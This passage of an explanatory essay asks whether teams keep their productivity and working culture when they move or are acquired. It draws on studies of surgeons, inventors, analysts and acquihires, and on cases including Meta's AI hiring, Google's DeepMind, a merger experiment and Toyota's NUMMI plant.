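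In the data, the surgeon performing a typical operation had done about 32 at the same hospital in the previous quarter, whereas a surgeon who has just changed hospitals has done none there. If the basic estimate holds over that range, a typical patient's risk of death would be about 2.6% with the newcomer, compared with 1.8% with the surgeon who had done 32. That difference is serious for patients, but it also suggests that most of the newcomer's skill has come with her. The gap should shrink as she operates more at the new hospital.

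Huckman and Pisano considered two explanations. A busy surgeon gets to know a hospital's staff, equipment and routines, but she also brings in a lot of money and can demand the best nurses. They used her share of the hospital's bypass operations as a rough measure of her influence. After they allowed for it, familiarity still seemed to matter, but the difference between operations at the same hospital and elsewhere became statistically weak. The direction of cause is also a little uncertain. They measured how busy a surgeon was by her operations in the previous quarter, so her current results could not explain it, but years of good results at one hospital may bring her more patients there.

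### When a collaborator dies

When a surgeon moves to another hospital, the whole team, the equipment and the building all change at once. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, isolated the value of one colleague by studying American inventors who had lost a collaborator to an early death, which, unlike a resignation, seldom has much to do with how well the collaboration was going.

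Researchers linked patents to tax records and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They matched each with a living inventor who was born in the same year and had applied for the same number of patents by the time of the death. They then compared about 14,000 co-inventors of those who died with about 13,000 co-inventors of the living matches. The two groups' earnings and patents followed similar paths until the deaths and diverged afterwards.

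Eight years later, the bereaved inventors earned about 4% less than they otherwise would have, or roughly $7,000 a year. Their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15% lower. The loss grew gradually, partly because joint work already under way continued to produce patents and income for some time. Grief may have played a part, but its effects would probably have faded over those eight years, while the loss kept growing.

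Jaravel and colleagues ruled out disruption to the firms as the main cause of the loss by looking at the dead inventors' other coworkers, whom disruption should also have hurt. The loss was greater for people who had worked closely with the dead inventor. Most of it was joint patents the pair could no longer produce, and the survivors' own work suffered less.

Jaravel and colleagues also asked whether some pairs were well matched from the start or became more valuable to each other over time, and found more evidence for the second explanation. This fits the transactive memory experiments, in which people who had trained together built better radios. The finding gives a host some reason to pay for a team with a long history, but it also suggests that a host could develop the same advantage among its own staff by keeping them together long enough.

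The figures do not measure how much people lose by moving. Someone who leaves a group of six loses five close colleagues at once, but she can still call them and sometimes works with them again. For teams of inventors who applied for a patent together in 2002, 21.6% of the members' patents with other owners in the surrounding years also named at least one teammate. Those owners are typically employers, so many collaborations seem to outlast a shared job.

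### Meta's team of stars

In 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried to build an elite AI group largely by hiring its rivals' staff. That June it agreed to invest about $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In the memo announcing the group, Mark Zuckerberg named 11 other recruits, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

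Reports of the offers vary. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people could expect close to that much. Bloomberg reported that Ruoming Pang, who had run a team building AI models at Apple, accepted a package worth more than $200 million over several years.

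Two of the recruits, the researchers Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, returned to OpenAI after less than a month, *WIRED* reported in August 2025. Wang was still at Meta in April 2026, when it released Muse Spark, which Axios called the company's first AI model under him. The Hindustan Times reported in August that Meta had also released Muse Glimmer, a model that others can download and run themselves.

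Star analysts who moved to a new bank later left it at about the normal rate for analysts. Groysberg and colleagues thought it striking that 36% left within three years and another 29% in the two years after that, or 65% in all. But IESE put turnover among analysts in the same period at 18.6% a year, including retirements and dismissals. At that rate, 64% of any group would be gone in five years.

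Earlier research gives conflicting hints about how well such a group should perform. Meta's recruits were starting something new, often without their old colleagues, and analysts who moved that way did worst. But the recruits joined a company with enormous computing power, and moving to a richer employer protected analysts' rankings. Some also moved with colleagues. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai had worked together at Google and moved as a group to OpenAI, then to Meta.

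Writers on management also disagree about filling a team with stars. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What It Takes to Make 'Star' Hires Pay Off* advised employers to surround top people with equally good colleagues, which it said improved their work and made them less likely to leave. Forbes' *Research Says Star Talent Alone Won't Save Your Team* (2025) described research on whether adding top performers might make a team worse.

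Meta's models cannot settle whether the recruits' performance survived the move, because nobody can observe what the company would have built if it had kept its old researchers and spent the money on computers instead. Meta was also investing heavily in data centres, and in October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs elsewhere in its AI division. A good model might be due more to the chips than to the recruits, and a poor one might have been worse without the recruits. Some team members may also have lost more than others by moving. Using evidence from American football, MIT Sloan Management Review's *When 'Stars' Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* argued that portability sometimes depends on the particular job. For example, a researcher who depends on her old employer's private software might struggle where a theorist would not.

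### Output and culture

An analyst's ranking is a poor guide even to the quality of her analysis. According to *Are Stars' Opinions Worth More?*, investors say they value responsiveness highly in a star but put accurate profit forecasts and good stock picks near the bottom of about a dozen qualities. A star may therefore fall in the ranking because her new bank has fewer salespeople to call clients, even if her research is as good as before. She could also keep her place despite worse research by calling clients more often herself.

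The ranking shows even less about her values. Suppose she has always refused to praise a company she thinks is in trouble, and her new bank wants that company's business. If she praises it, clients may not notice for years, and she will keep her rank. If she refuses, her bosses may give her less support, and she may lose her rank. That would look like a loss of ability in the data, even though it happened because she kept her standards.

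Deaths after surgery are a much better measure, because they are what patients and surgeons care about most. But a surgeon can get excellent results at a new hospital by dropping her old habits and adopting the hospital's. Patents have the opposite weakness, since an inventor may keep every habit she learned from her old colleagues and still produce less without those colleagues. Owen, the reviewer in the group of six, was as careful as ever, but his new colleagues did not know what his request for raw data meant, and he would have looked like a failed hire on any measure of output.

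Some of the banks had habits that a researcher could have tracked directly. From 1992, Lehman Brothers required every analyst's presentation to mention at least two colleagues, to get its stars to think as a team. By June 1995, Lehman had lost 15 stars in 15 months, following the departure of a popular research director. A researcher could count how often their later presentations still mentioned a colleague when nobody required it, which their rankings don't measure.

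Sanford Bernstein, a research firm that developed an unusually high share of its own analysts into stars, avoided hiring from rivals. Groysberg and colleagues reported that it did so because it believed even clever young analysts would be unable to change their habits and do things the Bernstein way. The firm assumed that people bring their working culture with them, and it wanted to keep its rivals' culture out.

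## Whether bought teams stay and keep their way of working

An acquihire keeps the team together on the day of the sale, which on the group view should protect its joint know-how. But unlike the star analysts who changed banks, many of the employees did not choose their new employer. Founders usually settle the sale with the buyer and a few early investors, and most of the staff find out afterwards.

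### How many people leave

In a draft of *Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020), J. Daniel Kim, a management scholar at the Wharton School, compared people who joined firms through acquisitions with people the same firms had recruited normally. He used US Census Bureau records that link workers to employers to identify about 3,700 high-tech start-ups, all less than ten years old, that other firms bought between 1990 and 2011. He left out founders and the earliest employees, who might have had a say in the sale, and anyone who worked for the buyer for less than two quarters.

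That left about 230,000 acquired workers. Kim matched them with 1.6 million ordinary hires of the same sex and similar age and earnings who had joined the same buyers in the same years. He counted a worker as gone in a given year only if the buyer paid them nothing that year. The figures below for acquired workers are the rate for ordinary hires plus his estimated difference between the two groups.

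| Year after joining | Ordinary hires gone | Acquired workers gone |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11% | 33% |
| Second | 35% | 49% |
| Third | 52% | 61% |

Before matching, 34% of acquired workers left in their first year, compared with 12% of other hires. Somers gave the figures as 33% and 12% in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*, an article for MIT's business school about an earlier version of the paper. The published version, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024), also found significantly higher turnover among acquired workers.

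Nearly all of the difference in departures between acquired workers and ordinary hires arose in the first year. Among those who stayed past that year, about 42% of the acquired workers and 46% of the ordinary hires had left by the third. Kim thought that people learn quickly whether a new employer suits them, and that those it suits tend to stay. A buyer that still has most of its new team after a year therefore has some reason to expect that the rest will leave no faster than ordinary hires.

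Kim argues that the early departures happen because acquired workers did not choose the buyer. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he gave the example of an online fashion start-up whose staff suddenly learned that Walmart was buying their company and that they would have to move to Arkansas. Amazon had also been in talks to buy the company, and some of the staff might have been happy to work there, but nobody had asked them.

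To test this, he measured how entrepreneurial each firm was by the share of people leaving it before the purchase who went on to young companies. He called a move a mismatch if that share was higher for the worker's old employer than for the buyer. In the first year, a mismatch raised departures among acquired workers by about 8 percentage points. It made almost no difference to ordinary hires, who presumably knew what they were joining.

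By the third year, acquired workers were about 12 percentage points more likely than ordinary hires to have left if a staid company had bought their entrepreneurial start-up. Without that mismatch, the gap was only about 4 points, which could easily be due to chance. In the first year, however, the gap was 17 points even without the mismatch. The mismatch therefore explains the lasting difference better than it explains the early departures.

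Some of the people in that rush may have been dismissed, since the records don't distinguish resignations from dismissals. Kim offered several reasons to doubt that buyers were dismissing staff en masse. Everyone in the sample had worked for the buyer for some months. Acquired workers who left were about as likely to become unemployed as ordinary hires who left. If buyers had wanted only the technology, they would have shed more staff from start-ups with patents, but they didn't. These checks make mass dismissals unlikely, although a good programmer who loses her job may find another so quickly that she never appears as unemployed.

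Kim told Knowledge at Wharton that the effect was stronger for "the very best employees", despite share options designed to keep them for three or four years. His estimates support a narrower claim, and they rely on high pay, which is an imperfect measure of who is best. Among ordinary hires, the top quarter of earners were less likely to leave than their lower-paid colleagues. Among acquired workers, that gap was about half as large by the second year, but high earners were still about 2 percentage points less likely to leave than the colleagues who had arrived with them.

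*Acquired employees versus hired employees* (Ng and Stuart, 2022) provides better evidence about senior people. It used more than 30 million CVs to study two decades of purchases of venture-backed start-ups, and it too found much higher turnover among acquired staff than among matched recruits. The difference was larger for people in higher positions and those with advanced degrees, and departures were most common in important executive, technical and sales roles. An elite research team consists largely of such people. Only about 7% of the start-ups in Kim's study were scientific research companies, so his averages may understate the risk of losing staff after buying one.

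If Kim is right about choice, licence-and-hire deals should do better than acquihires, because each person can refuse the offer, as Inflection's staff could when Microsoft recruited them. But the choice isn't entirely free, since refusing may mean staying at a company that has just lost its leaders.

### What is left of the team

A team that loses a third of its members can lose well over a third of its joint know-how. Suppose a buyer acquires a team of 30 in which every two people have learned to work together, making 435 pairs (30 × 29 ÷ 2). If 10 people leave, roughly Kim's first-year rate for acquired workers, the remaining 20 form 190 pairs, or 44% of the original number. If only 4 leave, about the rate for ordinary hires, 325 pairs remain, or 75%. At the third-year rate for acquired workers, about 12 people would remain, with 66 pairs, or 15%.

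The share of working pairs that survives is roughly the square of the share of people who stay, so retention matters more to a buyer that wants a team's way of working than to one that wants 30 skilled individuals. But even if 10 of the 30 leave, the buyer still has 190 working pairs. If it had hired 30 strangers, it would have started with none and had to wait for them to develop.

In practice, some pairs are more valuable than others. A team might hardly notice losing two people who seldom spoke, but the group of six lost a good deal when Owen left. The arithmetic also leaves out what happens to the people who leave. In the example, the 10 who leave form 45 pairs among themselves, which they may take to a competitor.

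The drug company Eli Lilly bought Hybritech, a San Diego biotechnology start-up, in 1986. According to Recruiting News Network's *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition* (2024), most of Hybritech's senior managers soon left because the two cultures clashed. Former employees founded companies including Amylin and IDEC, some of which competed with Lilly. Hybritech's way of working may well have survived, but outside Lilly. *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship* (Kim, 2020) found more generally that a purchase substantially increased the rate at which a start-up's employees founded their own companies.

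Some buyers may not mind losing a team's culture as long as no rival gets the team. In the model in *Startup Acquisitions* (2023), either of two competing firms may buy a start-up mainly to keep its staff from the other, even when the purchase looks unprofitable in itself. *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* (Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, 2024) shows that a buyer might also want to eliminate the start-up as a competing employer, so that specialists have fewer places to work and less power to bargain over pay. Neither paper establishes how often this happens. But a buyer with either motive would make little effort to preserve a team's habits, and its failures would lower the average results in studies of bought teams.

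### What happens to those who stay

Kapoor and Lim (2007), in *The impact of acquisitions on the productivity of inventors at semiconductor firms*, used patents to follow inventors whose firms were bought in 54 purchases by American chip companies between 1991 and 1998. They compared these inventors both with inventors at similar firms that had stayed independent and with the buyers' own inventors.

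Acquired inventors were less productive than those at independent firms for all five years after the purchase. They were also less productive than the buyer's own inventors for the first two years, but about equally productive from the third. This suggests that they had become ordinary inventors for a company of that kind, as would be expected if rewards determine how people work. A manager who compared them only with the buyer's own inventors would have missed the continuing gap with independent firms and concluded that they had settled in.

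Kapoor blamed both incentives and disruption when he discussed the study in INSEAD Knowledge's *Buying companies for new competencies*. Large companies find it hard to match the rewards of small ones, where people have more control over their work and a bigger share of the profits. Reorganisation also interrupts work, usually more at the bought firm than at the buyer. Inventors did better when the two firms' routines were alike, which fits the disruption explanation but is discouraging for a buyer that wants a new way of working. They also did better when their skills overlapped moderately with the buyer's, and when their old firm was large relative to the buyer.

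*Acquisition integration and productivity losses in the technical core* (Paruchuri, Nerkar and Hambrick, 2006) examined 3,933 inventors in the drug industry whose companies had been acquired. Merging the companies' operations generally reduced the inventors' output, most of all for those who had lost the most status and were no longer central to the combined company's work. Owen also lost his standing when he changed jobs. An acquired inventor can lose hers even if all her old colleagues come with her, because she now has to persuade new people.

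More recently, *Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation* (Ornaghi and Cassi, 2026) used European patents to follow drug inventors through company purchases made between 1988 and 2015. A purchase raised the share of inventors who moved to another company by 12 to 19 percentage points, and the share who stopped patenting by 8 to 18 points. Those who moved produced about two fewer patents each than similar inventors whose firms had not been bought, a fall of about 30%. Those who stayed produced nearly one fewer each.

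Among the inventors who stayed, those who worked with the buyer's staff lost very little, and the loss fell mainly on those who did not. This is some evidence for bringing the two groups together, though the buyer may have invited its best new inventors to collaborate and left the others with projects it meant to close.

Drug companies also seldom buy a firm for its people, as Ornaghi and Cassi acknowledged. They usually want a drug or a patent, and may have no use for the laboratory that produced it. After Glaxo bought Wellcome in the 1990s, it closed Wellcome's main British research site, where 1,500 people worked. The drug studies are therefore better evidence of the damage a careless buyer can do than of how much a careful buyer can preserve. A fall in an inventor's patenting also doesn't show how much her working habits changed, if they changed at all.

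### Merging a team or leaving it alone

A host could try to avoid the damage by leaving a bought team alone, but the rest of the organisation would then gain little from the purchase. Suppose a company buys the group of six to check its product engineers' results. If the group keeps its own building, calendar and change log, the engineers may send it their data too late, in a form it cannot use, or not at all. Moving the six in with the engineers would get them the data on time, but they would have to fit the two weeks for attacking a result into the engineers' schedule.

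A company that buys a technology firm faces what *Organizing for Innovation* (Puranam, Singh and Zollo, 2006) calls the coordination-autonomy dilemma. It has to coordinate the firm's work with its own to use the firm's technology, but avoid disturbing that work so the firm keeps inventing. Puranam and his colleagues found that merging bought firms into the buyer's own units made all of them less likely to launch new products immediately after the purchase. Merging also made a launch less likely for firms that had never launched a product before. The harm disappeared once a firm's work had matured beyond these stages.

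These results suggest that a host should wait before merging a bought team, particularly one that is still exploring. Many elite research teams are still exploring, since they have methods and ideas but no finished product. However, if merging a team later no longer delays its products, that may be because the members who most disliked the new arrangements have left and the rest have learned to work as the buyer does.

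*Integrating Acquired Capabilities* (Puranam, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2009) describes two ways that merging a small team into a large unit does damage. First, it weakens motivation. A member's pay depends less on her own effort and more on that of people she hardly knows, so she has less reason to work hard. Second, it disrupts routines, because sharing a department with the buyer's staff usually means adopting common procedures and a common boss. The new procedures would threaten the team's habits even if every member stayed as motivated as before.

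Buyers nevertheless have good reason to merge some teams. In 207 technology purchases by 49 makers of computer hardware, Puranam and colleagues found that buyers were more likely to merge a firm that made a component than one that made a standalone product. A component has to fit the rest of the machine, so its designers must keep adjusting to other people's work.

But the buyers were less inclined to merge the teams when the two sides already had common ground, meaning knowledge that they shared and knew they shared. People who can predict what their counterparts will do need fewer common procedures. AMD and World Labs had been working together for about a year before their deal, so AMD may have less need to merge the team. The study did not measure how much of a firm's way of working survived.

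*Acquiring New Technologies and Capabilities* (Ranft and Lord, 2002) examined the acquisition process in seven detailed cases. Ranft and Lord argued that autonomy protects know-how that depends on relations within the bought firm, but can keep it from reaching the buyer. Frequent, open communication, preferably face to face, helped each side learn what the other knew. So a host might leave a team's structure alone and still send its own staff to work beside it, much as the Glasgow physicists worked beside Checkhov. Seven cases are too few to establish how often this succeeds.

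Kim's published study supports keeping teams separate. The gap in turnover between acquired workers and ordinary hires was smaller when the buyer ran the start-up as a distinct unit. It was also smaller for people who had worked at the start-up longer and for teams whose founders were still in place. But buyers choose which start-ups to keep separate, so separation may not fully explain the smaller gap. *Target Startup's Organizational Structure and Acquirer's Integration-Separation Decision* found that buyers were more likely to separate start-ups with complex internal structures, and these may have kept more of their staff anyway.

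The evidence that founders matter is stronger. In *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, a 2026 working paper, Kim and Kim studied start-ups whose founders had died early, because such deaths rarely result from trouble at the company. More employees left after a founder died, particularly those who had worked with the founder longest. The effect was larger in older and bigger start-ups, which might be expected to depend less on their founders.

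A buyer can drive founders away by handling their team badly. *Acqui-hires*, a study by Boyacıoğlu, Özdemir and Karim, found that buyers usually kept a team whole and gave its founder a high position when the team's know-how was disruptive, meaning it could upset existing ways of doing business. Buyers tended to disperse teams with more conventional know-how. Founders were more likely to leave early when the way the buyer treated the team did not suit its know-how. If Kim and Kim are right, some of the founders' staff would then follow them.

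### Google and DeepMind

Google has tried both arrangements with the same group. In January 2014 it bought DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. The press reported prices from $400 million to $650 million.

The founders also negotiated terms under which DeepMind would stay in London, Google would not use its technology for military purposes, and an ethics board would oversee its work. In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, a magazine from the publisher of *The Economist*, that the two sides had signed an agreement giving the board control of any AGI that DeepMind built.

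DeepMind could protect its habits by staying in London under its own managers, but it needed Google's help to make the ethics board work. Google never announced the board's members, and according to Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024), a history of DeepMind and OpenAI, the board met only once, in 2015, at the offices of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

DeepMind flourished as a research group. Google paid for its computers and covered its losses, which reached £477 million in 2019. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold system predicted the shapes of proteins far more accurately than earlier methods. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Neither project had to fit into a Google product, so Google could leave the team largely alone.

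DeepMind's leaders still wanted a stronger guarantee than Google's goodwill. For several years they negotiated for a separate legal structure, similar to a non-profit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that a board of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. By then DeepMind depended on Google for money and computing power, which probably weakened its bargaining position. The founders were in a better position to demand legal independence in 2014, when they could still have refused to sell.

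The case for leaving DeepMind alone weakened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google now wanted a large language model for its search engine, email and phones. In the hardware study's terms, DeepMind's work was becoming a component. Google had a second AI laboratory, Google Brain, in California, and training competing models at both would have divided its researchers and computers. In April 2023 it merged them as Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that combining the two would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI".

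Google seems pleased with the result. The merged laboratory produced the first Gemini models that December, and in 2024 Pichai moved more of the company's model-building teams into it, and then the Gemini app team.

Members of the laboratory have given more mixed accounts. Bloomberg reported in June 2024 that the shift from research towards products had frustrated some researchers. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing current and former staff, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research that might help competitors, and held back some papers on generative AI for six months. Hassabis told *The Guardian* that summer that, if it had been up to him, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer and produced more work like AlphaFold. But he was still running the organisation more than eleven years after selling it, and Legg was still there.

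The promise about military work fared worse than the research. In May 2024 nearly 200 employees signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with armed forces, as *TIME* reported that August. In February 2025 Google removed from its published principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis and another executive signed the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Outsiders can't tell whether he had changed his mind about the risks or still held his earlier view and thought he could do more good by staying.

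DeepMind's skill in research outlasted the sale, and its habit of publishing freely lasted for most of the nine years it spent as a separate unit. Most of its staff by 2023 had joined after Google bought it, so the original team must have passed its habits on to them. The merger may not have caused the later secrecy. OpenAI also became much less willing to publish its methods, though no larger company had bought it. An independent DeepMind would have faced the same competition and would have needed someone else to pay for its computers.

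## Whether a small group can change the organisation it joins

DeepMind kept its habits for years while it worked apart from the rest of Google. Many buyers also hope that a few careful newcomers will make everyone else more careful, but the newcomers are usually heavily outnumbered, and the existing staff influence them too.

### Hiring, socialisation and turnover

In *Keeping the Faith* (1991), the management scholars J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll built a mathematical model of how an organisation passes on its culture as people come and go. The model gives each member a score between 0 and 1 for how closely she fits the culture that management wants. The scores depend on whom the organisation hires, how it socialises them and who leaves. In a later book, they extended the model to growth, decline, mergers and terrorist organisations.

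A simplified version needs only one rule for each of these. Recruits' scores follow a bell curve around an average R, which is higher if the organisation is choosy. Each year, a member with score C then changes by

m(1 − C) + w(A − C)

where A is the average score of all staff. The first term is management's pull towards a perfect fit, and the second is her colleagues' pull towards the average. Her chance of leaving that year is

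b + a(1 − C)

where b is the rate at which even perfectly suited people leave, and a is the extra effect of not fitting in.

Suppose m is 0.2, w is 0.3 and the average score is 0.8. A newcomer who scores 0.4 gains 0.12 from management's pull and 0.12 from her colleagues', so she reaches 0.64 after a year. If b is 0.1 and a is 0.3, her chance of leaving in that year is 28%, compared with 16% for an average colleague.

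In this version, colleagues make one another more alike, but their pulls on people above and below the average cancel out, so only management, hiring and departures can move the average. If new recruits make up a share h of the staff each year, and departures are random, the average settles at (m + hR) ÷ (m + h). With R at 0.5 and m still at 0.2, an organisation that replaces 10% of its staff each year settles at 0.83, and one that replaces 40% settles at 0.67. The organisation that replaces 40% recovers faster from a disturbance, however, closing 60% of the gap each year instead of 30%.

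This helps to explain the surprising finding in Harrison and Carroll's 1991 paper that simulated cultures generally stabilised even when turnover was high, and that rapid growth and high turnover could make them more stable. Departures also help stabilise a culture when the people who fit worst leave soonest.

*Come Together* simulated mergers and found a different pattern. The two organisations' cultures blended more slowly when the merged company was growing, and faster when it was shrinking or when the buyer was large relative to the firm it bought. Growth may slow blending because it brings in recruits who know neither culture. These results depend on the model's assumptions, and real employees may behave differently.

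The model's most important assumption for a small group is that management defines a perfect fit. If a host buys the group of six but its managers still want speed, the six start with low scores and every process in the model works against them. If the managers decide they want what the six do, the long-serving staff become the misfits. Carroll told Stanford GSB (2006) that selective hiring, socialisation by management and the departure of misfits had the strongest effects after a merger. Managers control the first two and have considerable influence over the third. Schein also thought that leaders mattered most, but he based this on observing companies rather than on a model.

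### Thirty newcomers among a thousand

A small group can lose its culture through ordinary contact with other staff, even without pressure from managers. In a hypothetical example, 30 newcomers join 1,000 staff, and everyone moves halfway each year towards the average of the people they work with. The host organisation's average is held fixed at first.

If a share q of a newcomer's contacts are outside her group, the difference between the group and the host is multiplied by 1 − q/2 each year. When the host scatters the newcomers at random, about 97% of their contacts are outside the group, so 51.5% of the difference remains after one year and 4% after five. If the host puts them in a separate unit where only 10% of their contacts are outside the group, 95% remains after one year and 77% after five.

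The separate unit preserves the group's ways, but few people outside it encounter them. If the host's average can also move and contact is mutual, scattering the newcomers moves the host by 2.8% of the original difference after five years, while keeping them in a separate unit moves it by 0.7%. The buyer faces the dilemma between coordination and autonomy described earlier, but here even scattering the newcomers spreads very little of their culture.

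The host would change more if people paid more attention to the newcomers. If everyone, including the newcomers, gave each newcomer's example ten times the weight of an ordinary colleague's, and the group were scattered, the two sides would eventually meet 23% of the way towards the newcomers' position instead of 3%. A host could also put all 30 newcomers in one department with 30 of its own staff. If that department had little to do with the rest of the company, the two halves would meet halfway.

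Real people don't move halfway towards their colleagues every year. They may quickly copy a habit that saves time and never copy one that costs them a bonus. Friendships also affect how much people change. Harrison and Carroll (2002), in *The Dynamics of Cultural Influence Networks*, simulated organisations in which two members' influence on each other changed with how alike they were. The organisation's culture was more stable when people who had joined together started with stronger influence on one another. A group that arrives together might therefore keep its culture longer than calculated, but so might the cohorts of longer-serving staff it hopes to change.

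Some practical experience favours spreading people out so that each team has one or two. In *Security Mindset*, an essay on lessons from software security failures, a practitioner with more than 20 years in the field reported that most software engineers found the mindset hard to learn, but that teams did much better if one or two of their members became security "champions". In a team of eight, one champion makes up a seventh of each colleague's teammates, far more than 3%.

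But a lone champion has no like-minded teammates. By the arithmetic above, she would keep only 3% of her difference after five years, so something else has to sustain her. The same practitioner thought that incentives from leaders predicted the rate of security defects better than anything else. One employer threatened to dismiss any developer who marked a security flaw as closed without fixing it. This is one person's recollection and includes no figures, but it suggests how a company might make a few scattered experts effective.

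### Two private languages

Newcomers and existing staff can hinder each other even when they want the same thing and nobody has a bonus to protect. *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (Weber and Camerer, 2003) describes an experiment in which pairs of students each developed their own small culture and then had to merge with another pair.

Each pair had a manager and an employee, who were each given the same 16 photographs of offices. In each round, the experimenter pointed out eight of them in order to the manager, who described them so that the employee could pick them out in the same order. The faster they finished, the more both earned. At first a manager might describe the people in one photograph, their clothes, where they sat and what was on their computer screens. After several rounds, one pair just called that photograph "PowerPoint". Another pair named a photograph after a professor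 whose class they were both taking, because someone in it looked like him.

The pairs took 249 seconds on average in the first round and 48 seconds in the twentieth. Weber and Camerer then merged two pairs by giving a manager from one pair a second employee from the other. In the first round after the merger, the average time rose to 130 seconds. It fell again with practice, but in ten rounds the merged groups never matched the 52 seconds the pairs had averaged just before the merger. Each of the 11 merged groups was slower in its first five rounds than the original pairs had been.

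The merger also slowed the employee who already knew the manager's language. He took 114 seconds in the first merged round, while the newcomer took 146, and by the fourth round both took about 80. Groups of three that had worked together from the start were as fast as the original pairs, so adding a third person did not cause the slowdown.

Merged groups were still much faster than pairs had been in their first round, so the students had kept some of what they had learned. The merger also left three people doing the work of four, and after Weber and Camerer allowed for that saving, the merged groups overtook the original pairs in the sixth round. An owner who judged the merger after five rounds would have called it a failure.

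Before the merger, the students forecast how long the merged groups would take, and 33 of the 43 usable forecasts were too optimistic. The average guess was 69 seconds per round, but the merged groups took 86. The students made these errors even though they knew both pairs' times and could earn money for a good forecast.

Afterwards the students tended to blame one another. On a nine-point scale of competence, employees from the acquired pair gave their old manager 6.7 and their new one 4.8. The acquiring pair's employees gave their manager 7.3 and the newcomer 6.2, although they recognised that the newcomer had the harder job. Managers also rated the newcomer lower, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In one session a manager kept mentioning the coffee mugs in a photograph that the new employee's old pair had called "cupboard in back". When the employee asked about the cupboard,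 the manager snapped, "I don't know, just look for the coffee mugs!"

Owen was in a similar position, because his new colleagues did not know what he meant when he asked for raw data. They could easily decide that he was difficult or not very good when they just hadn't learned to understand him. Weber and Camerer suspected that managers in such groups would fire newcomers too soon, and newcomers would quit too soon, because neither side expected communication to improve as fast as it did.

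The experiment captured only one part of culture. The students' only reason to prefer "PowerPoint" to another name was that they were used to it, whereas a company's staff may have good reasons to resist two weeks of attacks on every result. The students also had only ten short rounds together. A McKinsey consultant suggested to Weber and Camerer that giving both sides a new task would help, because neither could then fall back entirely on its old habits.

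### Three groups that had an effect

Some small groups have changed much larger ones. At a car plant in Fremont, California, Toyota managers introduced their way of working to a large American workforce. Pixar's leaders did something similar at Disney's animation studio, and Wernher von Braun's German rocket engineers shaped an American space centre. General Motors (GM), Toyota's partner at Fremont, later moved managers from there to its other plants, and the table includes them too.

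| Case | Who held authority | Did the group stay together? | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota at Fremont | Toyota, which ran the plant | Yes, at one plant | Until the plant closed, about 26 years |
| GM managers after Fremont | Other GM executives | No | Small and slow to appear |
| Pixar at Disney | Pixar's leaders, who ran both studios | Yes, in its own studio | At least 12 years |
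| Von Braun's team | Von Braun on technical matters, the Army and then NASA on aims | Mostly, until the early 1970s | About 25 years, then fading |

Three of these four cases are famous successes, and few people write books about a group that was absorbed without changing the organisation it joined. The cases can therefore show how a small group has changed a large one, but not how often a buyer should expect this to happen.

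### Fremont's old workforce

GM closed its Fremont plant in 1982. Its workers had filed more than 4,000 grievances, and more than 20% of the workforce was absent at a time, according to *No Problem, No Improvement*, the account of a Toyota manager who worked on labour relations at the reopened plant. GM and Toyota reopened it in 1984 as a joint venture, New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI). Lean Blog's *Inside NUMMI* (2025) says Japanese carmakers were setting up American factories partly to ease a trade dispute between the two countries.

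The United Auto Workers union wanted the new plant to hire from its old members, and about 85% of the first workforce had worked there under GM. In return, Toyota insisted on an agreement that let workers find and solve problems themselves. Toyota sent several hundred of the new team and group leaders to Japan to learn its methods on a working production line. It also gave line workers a cord to pull when something went wrong. A team leader came to help, and if they couldn't fix the problem in time, the line stopped. Under GM, stopping the line had been almost unthinkable.

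*The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) reports that in 1987 NUMMI took 19 hours to assemble a car, compared with 16 at a Toyota plant in Japan and 31 at a GM plant in Massachusetts. NUMMI and the Japanese plant each had 45 assembly defects per 100 cars, and the Massachusetts plant had 135. *Cultural Transformation at NUMMI* still described NUMMI as a world-class plant in its tenth year.

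John Shook, who was there at the launch, wrote that the plant had been a "dysfunctional disaster" under GM and became a model with the same workers. Shook (2010) thought that saying Toyota had installed its system would explain little, so he described what managers had done. The Lean Enterprise Institute, which he led, quoted his main lesson, which was to start by changing "how people behave", not how they think. In the terms used here, Toyota started with habits. It is harder to say whether the workers came to hold Toyota's values, because the plant rewarded the new habits until it closed in 2010, so nobody saw what they would have done without the rewards.

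NUMMI was also an unusually good place to try this. The old plant had been shut for two years, so its managers had gone and its routines had lapsed. Many of the workers badly wanted their jobs back and had seen the old ways lead to the closure. A group that joins a busy, profitable company has neither advantage.

GM wanted to learn from Toyota and sent 16 of its managers to help start NUMMI. But a 2010 episode of the American radio programme *This American Life* reported that GM had no real plan for using those managers afterwards. When GM tried the team system at its plant in Van Nuys, a district of Los Angeles, managers and workers resisted. Workers feared losing the seniority rights that protected their jobs, and managers didn't want to give up authority. The plant closed in 1992. GM eventually adopted much of what it had seen at NUMMI, but it took many years.

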